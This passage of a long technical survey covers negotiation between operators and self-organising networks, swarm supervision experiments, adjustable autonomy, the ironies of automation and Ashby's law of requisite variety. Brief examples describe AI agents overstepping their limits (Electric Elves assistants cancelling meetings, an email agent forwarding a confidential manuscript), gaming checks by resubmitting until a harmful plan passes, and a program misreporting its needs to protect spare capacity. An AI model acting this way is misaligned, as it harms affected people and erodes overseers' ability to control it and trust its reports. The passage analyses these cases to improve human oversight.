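6. **Reopening.** If an assumption turns out to be wrong or conditions change, either side can ask to negotiate again. The old goal applies until they reach a new agreement.

In the fourth step, the two sides need a way to choose an option. Suppose each side scores each option from 0 to 10, where 0 means the option is no better than no agreement.

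| Delay | Energy | Value to the operator | Value to the other users | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 130 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 25 ms | 110 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| 30 ms | 95 | 5 | 7 | 35 |

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option with the largest product of gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the values of an option to the two sides, and d₁ and d₂ are the values each side gets without an agreement. In this example d₁ and d₂ are both zero, so the rule gives 25 milliseconds.

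Adding the values instead of multiplying them would give the same answer here, with totals of 12, 13 and 12. But a sum depends on the scale each side uses. If the other users scored out of 100 instead of 10, the totals would be 30, 58 and 75, and the choice would move to 30 milliseconds although nobody's wishes had changed. The products would all be ten times larger, so their order would stay the same.

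Now suppose the network has a fixed cap of 100 units. Only the 30-millisecond option is left, so there is nothing to negotiate. The operator gets three points less than at 25 milliseconds, and the other users get two more. Whether the cap is a mistake depends on the reason for it. If the power supply overheats above 100 units, the 25-millisecond option was never available. If somebody chose 100 because it was a round number, the cap rules out the option with the highest product for no good reason. Gerasimou and colleagues' objection to fixed thresholds applies only to the second kind of cap. An engineer can tell the two apart only if someone has recorded why the cap exists.

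A negotiation can also produce options that were not on the original list. Bellman studied lizards that had reasons both to feed and to behave aggressively. When movements for the two purposes clashed, a lizard substituted other movements, which let it combine both behaviours in one fluid sequence. The network's program might similarly offer 20 milliseconds for the cranes' control messages alone and a longer delay for their video, at a cost of 105 units. If the operator valued this at 9 and the other users at 6, the product would be 54, higher than for any of the first three options. MIT CSAIL's *Negotiation Information Dynamics*, a slide from a 1999 research project, points out that people may have no preferences about such novel options until a negotiation reveals them. A scoring formula that people wrote beforehand may therefore be a poor guide to the best offers.

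The record is most useful at the sixth step. Gerasimou and colleagues note that a system can gain and lose capabilities while it runs, and that its goals have to adapt. If new equipment lets the network provide 20 milliseconds for 105 units, the program can find in the record that energy use was the only objection to that option, and propose it again.

### The telecoms standards

The nearest working practice is intent-based management of telecoms networks. An intent states the result someone wants from a network and leaves the network's management software to work out how to achieve it. 3GPP, the international partnership that writes mobile network specifications, produces the main technical standard, and ETSI, the European telecoms standards institute, publishes it as *Intent driven management services for mobile networks* (2026). The standard covers every step in the crane example but makes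 only some of them compulsory.

The requester names an object, such as the radio network in a city, sets targets for it, and can also state the context in which a target applies. In one example, the target is for fewer than 2 per cent of handovers between cells to fail, and the context is a load above 80 per cent. The format keeps targets and contexts apart because, if the load were listed as a target, the software could treat a heavy load as a goal and try to bring it about.

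Before committing to anything, a requester can ask the software whether a request is feasible or have it look for the best achievable values. The software may use simulation to answer, and it does not change the network. A requester who cares about both energy and speed might receive two combinations of values, one that saves more energy and one that gives users faster connections.

When a requester submits a request, the software checks it, including for conflicts with other requests. If the request is infeasible, the software must be able to give the reason and recommend changes. The requester then decides whether to revise, suspend or withdraw the request.

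A feasible request can still need negotiation. An operator might ask for a 20 per cent cut in energy use, which the network could achieve by covering a smaller area or serving fewer users. The software cannot determine which option the operator would prefer, so it can send the operator the alternatives with their expected effects. The operator can then pick one, supply a formula for weighing them, or rate each from 0 to 100. If the operator dislikes the result, they can reject the software's choice and ask for another.

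The standard uses "shall" for the duty to report a result, a reason and recommendations, but "should" or "may" for most of the negotiation. A supplier can therefore follow the standard with software that refuses requests and explains why but does not bargain. The feasibility check is older than the negotiation feature. According to a 3GPP working document, the previous edition, Release 18, already supported the check when negotiation was still under study. As of the April 2026 text, 3GPP has not settled exactly what counts as an "outcome" or how the software should report an alternative's side effects.

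The rules for reopening a request are clearer. If the network meets a request and later falls short, the request's status changes from "fulfilled" to "degraded", and the software should send a report. If the requester changes the request, it returns to the start for a new feasibility check. The software may suspend a request because of a conflict or a shortage of resources, but a request that it cannot fulfil stays in place until the requester changes or deletes it. The goal therefore remains the requester's to change, much as in Bellman and colleagues' cycle.

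TM Forum, an association of telecoms companies, has defined a similar set of exchanges. Ericsson's *Intent in Modeling and Interface* (2022) lists three mandatory operations, for setting, removing and reporting on a request. The negotiating operations are optional and come in pairs. With "probe" and "estimate", the crane operator could ask how likely a request for a 20-millisecond delay is to succeed. With "best" and "proposal", the operator could ask for the most demanding requirements the network can meet. TM Forum's *TR291C Proposal of Best Intent Model v3.4.0* allows this question during operation as well as beforehand, so the operator could learn that a shorter delay had become possible.

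With the third pair, "judge" and "preference", the network queries the operator. TM Forum's *TR291G Preference of Intent Handling Outcomes* explains that the software predicts how each alternative would affect the requirements and reports those effects, not the technical details. An operator who asked for a certain delay could choose among three predicted delays without knowing how radio equipment works.

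Agreeing on goals during operation depends on good predictions. TM Forum's *IG1253C Intent Life Cycle Management and Interface v1.1.0* states that its optional procedures need software that can predict, which makes them harder to build. If the software forecasts that the network can deliver 25 milliseconds for 110 units, but the network then uses 125, the two sides have agreed to terms the network could not meet. The software should therefore store each forecast with the agreement and compare the forecast with the actual result.

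### What companies have tried

ETSI's *Intent-based RAN resource management* describes a demonstration that the Japanese mobile operator NTT DOCOMO and three related organisations completed in April 2025. A person asked for 10 per cent of the radio capacity in both directions, in one area, for six days. The software found the request feasible, and the operator reserved the capacity. When the person asked for 90 per cent instead, the software reported that this was infeasible and recommended a smaller share. The operator had to decide whether to change or delete the request.

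The demonstration included a working request, check and reasoned reply, but it barely counts as a negotiation. The team chose the two percentages so that one would pass and the other would fail, and the demonstration ended at the recommendation. It did not test whether the software could find a share that suited both the person asking and the network's other users.

TM Forum's *Autonomy breaks without coordination* describes a project that the forum's members showed in Copenhagen in June 2026. In its example, a customer asks in ordinary language for a connection with a delay below 50 milliseconds for 20 robots in Stockholm. If the network cannot meet the whole request without breaking existing commitments, the software works out alternatives, and an AI agent presents them to the customer in ordinary language.

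The same project covers negotiation between programs. Suppose an energy-saving agent proposes switching off a cell, which would push traffic onto a neighbouring cell that serves an important customer. Before the agent acts, a conflict manager compares the proposal with current commitments. It can approve the proposal, delay it until traffic is lighter, ask for a smaller change or reject it. If the proposal is rejected, the agent receives the reason and the limits it must respect, and can revise and resubmit it without a person taking part. The software can log each decision with the evidence it used. The project team expects the resulting automation to cut operators' running costs by more than 30 per cent, but this figure is a projection.

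Automatic resubmission is efficient, but it gives an agent repeated chances to find a harmful plan that the limits fail to rule out. If the conflict manager has no commitment on file for a small clinic, an agent that keeps revising its plan may eventually settle on one that cuts the clinic's service. This can happen without any intent, because the agent searches until a plan passes, as the search programs behind the robot cell's result checker do. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Lovén and Kangru, 2026) traces conflicts between such agents to missing coordination, which suggests that operators should look for overlapping responsibilities before they let the agents negotiate.

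Other projects are closer to commercial use but give less evidence about negotiation. TM Forum lists a 2026 project that checks a customer's plain-language request within seconds and proposes alternatives when the network cannot meet it. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI network slicing launches in 5G Advanced with Nokia and AWS* reports early pilots with the operators du and Orange, in which AI agents adjust network capacity to suit traffic, events and business customers' service targets. Adjusting a network to meet a target is different from agreeing on the target. None of these accounts measures whether people who negotiated with a network ended up with better goals than people who set them without negotiating.

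### Ethical preferences within fixed limits

Autili and colleagues want systems to negotiate over matters such as privacy and harm to wildlife, which are harder to measure than delay or energy. People disagree about what is acceptable in these matters and may change their minds. Laws, regulations and safety requirements would stay outside the negotiation. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, they call these fixed limits "hard ethics" and the choices that remain within them "soft ethics".

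One example is a drone that monitors the environment. It can change its route, its sensors and how much data it collects, but only within fixed aviation safety rules and airspace regulations. More frequent flights produce better data but may disturb animals and intrude on people living nearby. Residents may object to detailed images taken near their homes but not over a nature reserve, and a conservation agency may accept more disturbance in one season than in another. Designers cannot settle all these trade-offs before the drone enters service.

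Autili and colleagues would therefore have designers specify how the drone learns and updates people's preferences, rather than the preferences themselves. Suppose the drone's operator wants low flights every week, and the conservation agency objects because birds have begun to nest. The drone might propose flying higher for two months, which would give less detailed pictures. The operator could accept, or ask for one low flight at the end of the season. The drone would record whose preferences it considered, which rules applied and why it changed its route, so a regulator could check the decision later.

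Fixed limits are meant to stop a machine that negotiates over ethics from negotiating away its duties, but someone still has to set them. Privacy, for instance, is partly a legal matter, so a drone that treated it entirely as a preference might negotiate over something residents have a right to. Engineers would need to review each topic with people who know the law and exclude doubtful cases from negotiation.

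How the drone should choose is a harder problem. Nash's rule needs a number for every option, but Autili and colleagues want to avoid reducing privacy, fairness and sustainability to a single score. They have good reason, since a large enough gain in image quality could then outweigh any intrusion. Without a common score, the drone could look for a route that keeps every side above a minimum, and ask a person to choose if it finds several such routes or none. This would work for a weekly flight plan, but not for decisions made every few seconds.

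The paper is a research agenda, and Autili and colleagues say that they do not propose a concrete solution. They also say that most existing work on automated negotiation concerns prices. They plan simulations, case studies and tests with users. The drone example is an illustration, so there is no evidence yet that such a negotiation would converge or that residents would accept its results.

### Parts that vote on their own rules

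The crane operator's negotiation settles one goal between two sides. In a large self-organising system, many parts may have to share a limited resource repeatedly, and the rules for sharing it may also need to change. Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis studied this problem in 2012, drawing on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who had examined how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. The arrangements that lasted tended to have clear membership, rules suited to local conditions, a say in the rules for the people they affected, monitoring, and penalties that grew with repeated offences.

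Pitt and his colleagues translated such principles into a formal logic that a computer can execute, and called the result a self-organising institution. Its members are programs that request shares of a common resource. One member, the head, divides the resource by the current method, which the members can vote to replace.

Suppose ten members each want 20 units and only 100 are available. A queue gives the first five everything they want and the other five nothing, while a ration gives each member ten. If the same five are always last in the queue, they have a reason to propose a ration, and they need one more vote for a majority. If the ration passes, the system has to monitor for members that take more than their share, since otherwise the vote has no effect.

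In the researchers' simulations, institutions that followed more of Ostrom's principles were more likely to survive and to keep their members. But the monitoring and voting these principles involve also consume resources, and how much monitoring is worthwhile depends on how often members break the rules.

These results show that programs can sustain a shared resource under rules they revise themselves, but not that the rules will suit the system's owner, who may not be a member of the group. For example, ten network programs could vote for equal shares when the owner wants an emergency service to come first. Another of Ostrom's principles is that outside authorities should respect a community's right to make its own rules, which the owner of an engineered system cannot fully accept. Ostrom also distinguished everyday rules from the rules for changing them, which suggests a compromise. The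 owner can let the parts vote on how to divide the resource, but control which methods are on the ballot and who may vote.

### Misreported needs

Every method so far relies on what the parties report about themselves, and a party can gain by reporting falsely. In the crane example, the other users really value the 25-millisecond option at 5. If they report 4, its product falls to 32, below the 35 for 30 milliseconds. The rule then picks 30 milliseconds, which they value at 7, so they gain two points and the operator loses three.

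The operator can do the same. If the operator reports values of 3 for 25 milliseconds and 1 for 30, the products for those options fall to 12 and 7. The product for 20 milliseconds is still 20, so that option wins. It is worth only 2 to the other users, less than they would have got if both sides had been honest.

A designer cannot assume that the parties will report their preferences truthfully, even under a carefully designed decision rule. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if three or more outcomes are possible and the parties may have any preferences, every fixed rule for choosing one outcome either lets one party decide alone or sometimes lets a party gain by misreporting. The theorem does not cover rules that use chance or payments, and it does not show how often misreporting helps.

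In telecoms, customers may write their own formulas for how much they value a service. In one of ETSI's examples, no solution fully satisfies two requests, so the software may choose the one with the highest combined value. If the requests came from different customers, one who exaggerated every number could win capacity from one who did not. ETSI notes that formulas in different units may need converting to a common scale, but converting milliseconds to points would not show whether a customer had overstated the need for speed. Charging more for demanding requests would discourage exaggeration, but it would favour customers with more money.

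A machine's reports are easier to check than people's ethical preferences. If the network's program often estimates that an option needs 130 units and then uses 105, the record of forecasts will show the error, whether the cause is a poor model or a program that has learned to protect its spare capacity. But a few residents could send the drone hundreds of complaints to make their view look common. Autili and colleagues list protection against such manipulation as an open question.

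### Unequal and absent parties

Even if everyone is honest, the result depends on what each side could do without an agreement. Suppose the crane operator can rent a private network worth 7 on the same scale. The operator now gains only 3 from the 20-millisecond option and 1 from the 25-millisecond option, and would reject 30 milliseconds. With the options and the other users' values unchanged, the products for the first two options are 6 and 5, so Nash's rule picks 20 milliseconds. The other users end up with 2 points instead of 5.

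This may be fair between two companies, but it is less fair if one side is a hospital or a group of residents that cannot go elsewhere. One answer is to give the weaker side more weight, but someone has to choose the weight. A minimum is easier to explain. If people decide in advance that the other users must get at least 4 points, the 20-millisecond option is ruled out and the two sides settle on 25 milliseconds. This fixed limit protects the negotiation from the stronger party, but it is still only as reliable as the reported values, so where possible the minimum should refer to something measurable, such as the energy bill.

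People who take no part can do worse. If nobody speaks for the other users, the operator chooses 20 milliseconds. The telecoms standard makes this easy to overlook, because the software may show a requester how an alternative would affect their own other requests, but not anyone else's. ETSI set this limit so that customers would not learn about one another's requests. That is sensible for competing businesses, but a customer who would gladly accept a slightly longer delay to spare others never learns that the choice exists. The software can take the others into account only if they have submitted requests of their own.

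Autili and colleagues raise the same difficulty for people who cannot or do not take part in the drone's negotiation. Asking everyone under the flight path before each change of route would ground the drone. A local council might speak for residents and a conservation agency for the birds, but each has interests of its own. The drone's record should therefore show who was represented and by whom, so that people who were left out have something specific to challenge.

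### No time to bargain

Negotiation takes time, and some decisions cannot wait. If a radio mast fails while a crane is holding a container, the crane has to respond before anyone can discuss a longer delay. Bellman and colleagues also warn that arbitrary communication delays can make a system unstable. Two programs that bargain over old readings may keep correcting a shortage that has already passed.

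The two sides can instead negotiate beforehand, as with the emergency exceptions to fixed limits. Bellman and colleagues point out that a system never uses most of its advance plans, but that a rehearsed response is much faster than a new one. The crane's operator and the network could agree in advance that the crane stops at once if the delay rises above 40 milliseconds. It would then move at half speed once the connection is stable, and return to normal only under a new agreement. The telecoms standard similarly lets requesters rank their expectations, so the software can fall back from one to another without asking. In the TM Forum project, an approval can include a time limit and conditions for reversing the action.

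People still have to write these plans before they know what will happen, and a plan with no expiry time could stay in force after the emergency ends. The crane might then run at half speed for months after the mast was repaired, even though nobody had agreed to make that temporary goal permanent.

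## What human supervisors can handle

Someone has to notice that a crane is still running at half speed after the mast has been repaired. An operator in the loop would have had to approve the change of speed. An operator on the loop can watch many cranes at once but has to spot a bad choice in time.

The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided a supervisor's work into five functions: planning the task, teaching the plan to the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. In the harbour, the supervisor might decide which ship to unload first, enter the order and the speed limits, watch the cranes, stop one that swings too widely and change the limits the next day. Baum, Kiener and colleagues point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, because attention drifts and people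 get used to anomalies.

### Effort and the number of robots

Most experiments on supervising self-organising systems use robot swarms. A survey of the field, *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), compares an operator's effort to the running time of an algorithm. When robots work independently and each needs attention in turn, effort grows in proportion to their number n, written O(n). If each robot needs ten seconds of attention every two minutes, one person can look after at most 12.

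If one command works for any number of robots, the operator's effort stays constant, or O(1), as the swarm grows. For example, an operator might draw a search area on a map and leave the robots to divide it up and avoid collisions. If the operator has to coordinate the robots by hand, effort grows faster than the number of robots, since any two of them could get in each other's way. Self-organisation therefore makes large swarms manageable, but the advantage shrinks when the operator has to split the swarm or single out particular robots.

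A supervisor doesn't always need data on every robot. In one experiment in the survey, operators who saw only the swarm's estimated centre and average direction searched about as well as those who saw every robot's position. This fits Bellman and colleagues' preference for high-level instruments, at least for steering, though operators often still need to see individual robots to diagnose faults.

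People can also learn to predict a swarm. In another experiment, participants had to choose whether scattered robots should spread out or gather to cover the most ground. Over 50 trials, the share of correct choices rose from 60 to 80 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

A self-organising swarm may change size while someone is watching it. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and they had to report its colour and rate their workload. When the swarm had just shrunk by two drones, they tended to report a higher workload than when it had stayed the same size, as if some strain from the larger swarm remained. When it had just grown by two, they tended to report the same workload or a lower one.

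These differences disappeared when the swarm grew or shrank by eight drones or more, but accuracy then fell after an increase and rose after a decrease. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a big change resets the operator, and that designers could use one to clear the leftover strain. That may be reasonable when removing drones, but the drop in accuracy makes it a poor reason to add many at once. The effects were modest and the clips very short, so the study is weak evidence about a whole shift.

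### Ways to command a swarm

An operator can give a swarm commands in several ways:

- **Switching behaviours:** the operator picks a behaviour, such as spreading out or gathering, and the robots carry it out themselves.
- **Selecting members:** the operator marks a group of robots on the screen and gives a new behaviour only to them.
- **Steering leaders:** the operator drives one robot or a few, and the others respond to their movements.
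- **Changing the surroundings:** the operator places a virtual beacon, and every robot that comes within range adopts the beacon's behaviour.

According to the survey, operators had better control when the other robots could identify a leader and follow its heading. But when the robots' sensors were very inaccurate, leaders worked better if they looked like any other robot and influenced their neighbours' average heading.

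Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Swarm Interaction*, compared selection with beacons. Thirty-two people directed simulated swarms of 50 to 200 robots searching for information, in settings from open ground to cluttered spaces. Both methods offered the same behaviours, but people generally did better with selection, especially with larger swarms. A practical advantage of beacons is that the operator can broadcast to an area without knowing where the robots are.

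The same experiment included swarms with no operator. On open ground, even a simple autonomous program did better than the human operators. The program did much worse among complex obstacles, while people did about as well there as in the open. This suggests that human operators help most where the surroundings differ from what the designers planned for, and may only make the swarm perform worse elsewhere.

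### When waiting helps

Suppose a swarm is moving into a line when its operator decides it should form a ring. If the operator sends the order after five seconds, the robots might need another 40 seconds to form the ring, or 45 in total. If the operator waits 15 seconds, until the robots have evened out their spacing, they might need only another 20, or 35 in total. Researchers call this effect "neglect benevolence" because leaving the swarm alone for a while improves the result. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that it occurs in a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for calculating the best time to send the order.

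In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) looked for the effect in an experiment with 21 people. Each participant guided 40 simulated robots around an area 100 metres square to find 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together.

When the operator ordered a new direction, each robot misread it by a random amount. Every two seconds, each robot then replaced its heading with the average of its own and its neighbours'. For example, if three robots in a row head 40 degrees to the left of the ordered direction, 10 to the right and 60 to the right, and each averages only with those next to it, their headings become 15 left, 10 right and 35 right. The spread falls from 100 degrees to 50, and after another round to 25. A new order brings new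 errors, and the robots have to start averaging again.

Each person did the task under three conditions. In the first, there was no delay. In the second, orders took ten seconds to reach the robots, and the picture of the swarm was ten seconds old. The third had the same delays, but the screen also showed the robots' predicted positions.

| Condition | Average number of orders | Connectivity | Targets found |
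|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

Connectivity is zero when the swarm has split into separate groups, and rises as its robots become better linked. The delay made people wait to see the effect of one order before giving another, and the swarm stayed better connected. But they found fewer targets, presumably because they were steering by old information. With the predictive display, the number of targets found did not differ significantly from the number found without delay.

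The experiment therefore supports only part of the idea. Fewer orders made the swarm more cohesive, but nobody did better at the task by waiting. A cleaner test would have made people wait without also delaying the information they received.

Even when waiting helps, the best moment to intervene is hard to judge by eye. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people can learn to come close to the best timing, and that they do better with a display of the values on which the robots are converging. An operator on the loop needs this kind of help because the urge to correct a swarm is strongest when it looks disorderly, which may be just after the last correction.

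### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA's OFFSET programme tested swarms of drones and small wheeled robots at US military training sites built to resemble towns. Based on the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, which was brought to the same exercise to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

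The commander in Adams and colleagues' team worked in a building with no view of the vehicles, wearing a virtual-reality headset and using a three-dimensional model of the town. The vehicles searched for coded tags that stood for clues, hostile people and explosives. On the main days, the swarm had roughly 80 to 90 physical vehicles and at least 30 simulated ones.

The team wrote a mission plan beforehand. The commander launched it in phases and added orders, such as to survey a particular building. Software usually chose which robots would carry out an order, and the robots found their own routes. In all but one of the shifts, only the commander gave the swarm orders. Other people changed batteries, watched for danger and restarted equipment.

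To measure workload, the researchers recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture with a chest strap, speech with a microphone, and background noise with a meter. Neural networks turned these readings into estimates of mental, physical, listening and speaking effort. No eye tracker fitted the headset, so the researchers estimated visual effort with a standard model. Every five seconds, they combined these estimates into an overall workload score, counting 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload.

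Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable scores (3.1 per cent) were in the overload range. Adams and colleagues give 3.2 per cent, apparently because they divided by the number of normal scores. None were in the underload range, and the average score was about 47.

The overload came in bursts that the number of robots does not explain well. A third of it occurred on 16 November, when important visitors were watching. Commanders usually waited for blocked vehicles to free themselves after a launch, but that day the commander began issuing orders early to get the swarm moving. Overload appeared in 16 per cent of the scores during the visit and 5 per cent afterwards.

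The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It occurred the next day, before the main mission began, while the commander was trying to send orders through a failing communication network. Later in that shift, drones began to fall out of the sky in strong wind. The commander was receiving no data from the vehicles and could not start calling the drones back until about six minutes after the launch.

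One commander also reported feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose the vehicles. In one case, the commander had to pick out simulated drones from a list that included real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger people near the launch area. The work had gone from giving one order to many robots, which is O(1), to checking each robot separately, which is O(n).

The 3.1 per cent figure is rough. The neural networks came from an earlier study in which people supervised one simulated aircraft. The noise meter failed during every shift, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on the good readings. Visual effort was a fixed average, so the score could not rise when the commander had too much to look at, but stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort.

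Both commanders had helped develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week. The exercise is good evidence that an expert can command about a hundred robots when the software handles the details, but much weaker evidence about how an ordinary operator would do, or about what happens when the software stops handling those details.

### Systems that decide when to ask

The commanders were under heavy strain when they suddenly had to make decisions that software normally made. Adjustable autonomy is an attempt to manage such handovers by having the system decide when to hand a choice to a person and when to make it itself.

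Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe used the Electric Elves to study the problem. These were software assistants that the University of Southern California put into daily use in 2000. Each assistant worked for one researcher, rescheduling meetings if its user was running late, and could volunteer the user to give a talk. At first, it learned from the user's past answers which decisions to make alone. It asked the user about the others, but acted anyway if no answer came in time.

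Some of the assistants made embarrassing mistakes. One cancelled a meeting with the division's director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its user didn't reply in time. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, without accounting for the nuisance to everyone else. Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

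The early design treated a handover as a single choice between the person and the program. Scerri and his colleagues replaced it with planned sequences of steps, called "transfer-of-control strategies". An assistant might ask its user, wait for a set time, then take the decision back. It could also gain time by changing the arrangements, for instance by postponing a meeting once.

Suppose a good decision by the user is worth 10 points and the assistant's own decision is worth 6. There is an even chance that the user will answer within five minutes, and keeping colleagues waiting that long subtracts 3 points. Assume that any answer arrives at the end of the five minutes.

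- If the assistant decides at once, the result is worth 6.
- If it asks, waits five minutes and then decides for itself if necessary, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 3 = 5.
- If it first postpones the meeting, at a cost of 1 point, nobody has to sit and wait. The expected value is 8 − 1 = 7.

The assistant should therefore postpone the meeting and ask. The real assistants used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices whose consequences are partly random, to compare such sequences. The researchers report that the assistants did not repeat the earlier mistakes. But the method needs reasonable estimates of how likely the user is to answer, how good the answer will be and how much harm a delay would cause. A misjudgement about a meeting is also easier to repair than one about a drone.

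Cámara (2026), in *Rethinking Software Development as a Self-Adaptive Socio-Technical System*, gives the system another reason to call on a person. If AI agents make every change to a program successfully, the human team may gradually stop understanding it, which is an old problem. Cámara's model therefore includes the option of walking a person through a finished change, and under some conditions it selects this option even though the change has passed its technical checks. When saving time and money matters most, it may leave people out. All the model's numbers are invented, so it shows only that such a policy can be calculated.

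### The ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about the operators of industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. These leftover tasks may be the hardest and may not fit together into a sensible job. Picking real drones out of a mixed list is a good example of such a task.

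The operator also has to check that the automatic system is working properly. But the system is used because it makes some decisions faster or better than a person can, so the operator can't check each one in time. At best, the operator can judge whether the overall results look acceptable.

Watching for rare faults is difficult in itself. Bainbridge cited laboratory research showing that even a motivated person starts to miss things after about half an hour of watching a display where little happens. In a 2018 study by Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton, people who supervised a simulated automated car for 40 minutes detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as time went on. The OFFSET results do not contradict this, because those commanders always had enough to do. A self-organising system that worked well for weeks would be a much harder test of its supervisor's attention.

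Bainbridge also warned that operators lose skills they do not use, yet have to take over when something has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual. The evidence for this loss of skill is more mixed. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

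Doctors who work with AI may lose some skill within months. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the system, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a controlled trial, so other changes at the clinics could account for part of the fall.

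The pilots' results are more worrying for a supervisor, because supervising a swarm takes little manual skill but a lot of keeping track and diagnosis, the abilities that suffered. Taking over a self-organising system is harder still, because by then it may have a structure that nobody has seen before.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. An operator who watches only the output of the self-repairing robot cell sees nothing wrong until its last drill breaks. Engineers can reduce this risk fairly easily by showing operators the cell's remaining redundancy as well as its output.

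Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Airlines pay to train pilots in simulators. Owners who bought a self-organising system to employ fewer experts may be less willing to pay for training.

### Moving the effort before and after

If people are bad at constant monitoring, they could put more effort into Sheridan's other functions. Baum and colleagues propose this for AI agents that carry out long sequences of actions. In their "anticipatory oversight", a person mostly plans and teaches before the agent acts, then inspects what happened and learns from it afterwards.

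Before the agent acts, the supervisor writes a "normative agenda". It sets out the agent's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand control back. Afterwards, the supervisor reviews the agent's records and reasons, revises the agenda and starts the next round.

One example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings when the calendar is full, and each refusal is reasonable. But over a week, most refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader sees supervising students as an important duty and would object to the pattern, but could not have seen it in any single refusal. An agenda could require the agent to protect time for students and to check with the leader after declining several of them in a row.

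Checking every action would defeat the purpose of having the agent. If the agent handled 40 messages an hour through a 40-hour week, and each took 30 seconds to check, the leader would spend more than 13 hours a week checking them. Inspecting patterns takes much less time, but someone has to know which patterns to look for.

Under the proposal, the leader cannot stop most individual actions as they happen. If the agent forwards a confidential manuscript and no condition in the agenda covers the case, the leader finds out only after someone else has it. The proposal still holds the leader accountable, even if not at fault, because they could have taken precautions. This arrangement may be acceptable for correspondence, where the agent can send an apology, but the agenda should either forbid irreversible actions or require a person's approval for them.

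Baum and colleagues intend their approach to complement live intervention, and the handover conditions connect the two. Urgent handovers bring back Bainbridge's problem, because the person taking over has not been following the work and may be out of practice. The proposal is also a philosophical account, not an experiment. OFFSET is a partial precedent, since its teams planned each mission beforehand and debriefed afterwards, but its commanders also worked hard during the missions.

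## Where oversight fails

Better planning and review would make many supervisors more effective, but some limits on oversight follow from mathematics, and engineers can only design around them. Engineers can prevent ordinary programming faults, such as the one that started Amazon's cloud failure in October 2025.

### Eight disturbances and two responses

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), stated the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1956. He describes a game played on a table of rows and columns. A disturbance sets the row, a regulator (a person or a device) then picks the column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. In the tables the law covers, no outcome occurs twice in the same column, so a regulator that always picks the same column gets a different outcome for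 every disturbance.

Suppose a cooling plant has eight equally likely faults, which would warm a server room by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8 degrees. The operator can either do nothing or start a backup unit that removes 4 degrees. The best policy is to start the unit for rises of 5 degrees or more. The room then ends up 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees too warm, so four outcomes remain.

No cleverer policy can leave fewer than four. Each outcome occurs at most once in each of the two columns, so it can account for at most two faults, and eight faults need at least four outcomes. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. If V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the law becomes

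V_outcomes ≥ V_disturbances − V_responses

which here is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Ashby stressed that the law owes nothing to experiment. It is a fact about counting, so no new invention can overturn it.

The operator can still reduce the number of outcomes by using a cooling unit with more settings. A unit that can remove 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees leaves only two outcomes. Alternatively, the owner can tolerate more variation. Ashby required only that every outcome be acceptable, so if the servers can stand a rise of 4 degrees, the original two responses are enough. A system is therefore easier to supervise when a wider range of outcomes is acceptable.

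The law also limits supervisors who have many responses but a slow way of sending them. In exercises adapted from Ashby's, a general receives reports from ten signallers, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day. At two bits a letter, that comes to 576,000 bits a day. If the general can dictate only 500 bits a minute for 12 hours a day, the orders come to 360,000 bits. However good the reports are, the general's orders can counter at most 360,000 bits of enemy manoeuvres a day, and the troops have to deal with the rest themselves.

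### What it costs to absorb variety lower down

Self-organisation helps because the parts deal with many disturbances before these reach the supervisor. Ashby extended the law to cover such cases. If each outcome occurs k times in a column instead of once, then

V_outcomes ≥ V_disturbances − log₂ k − V_responses

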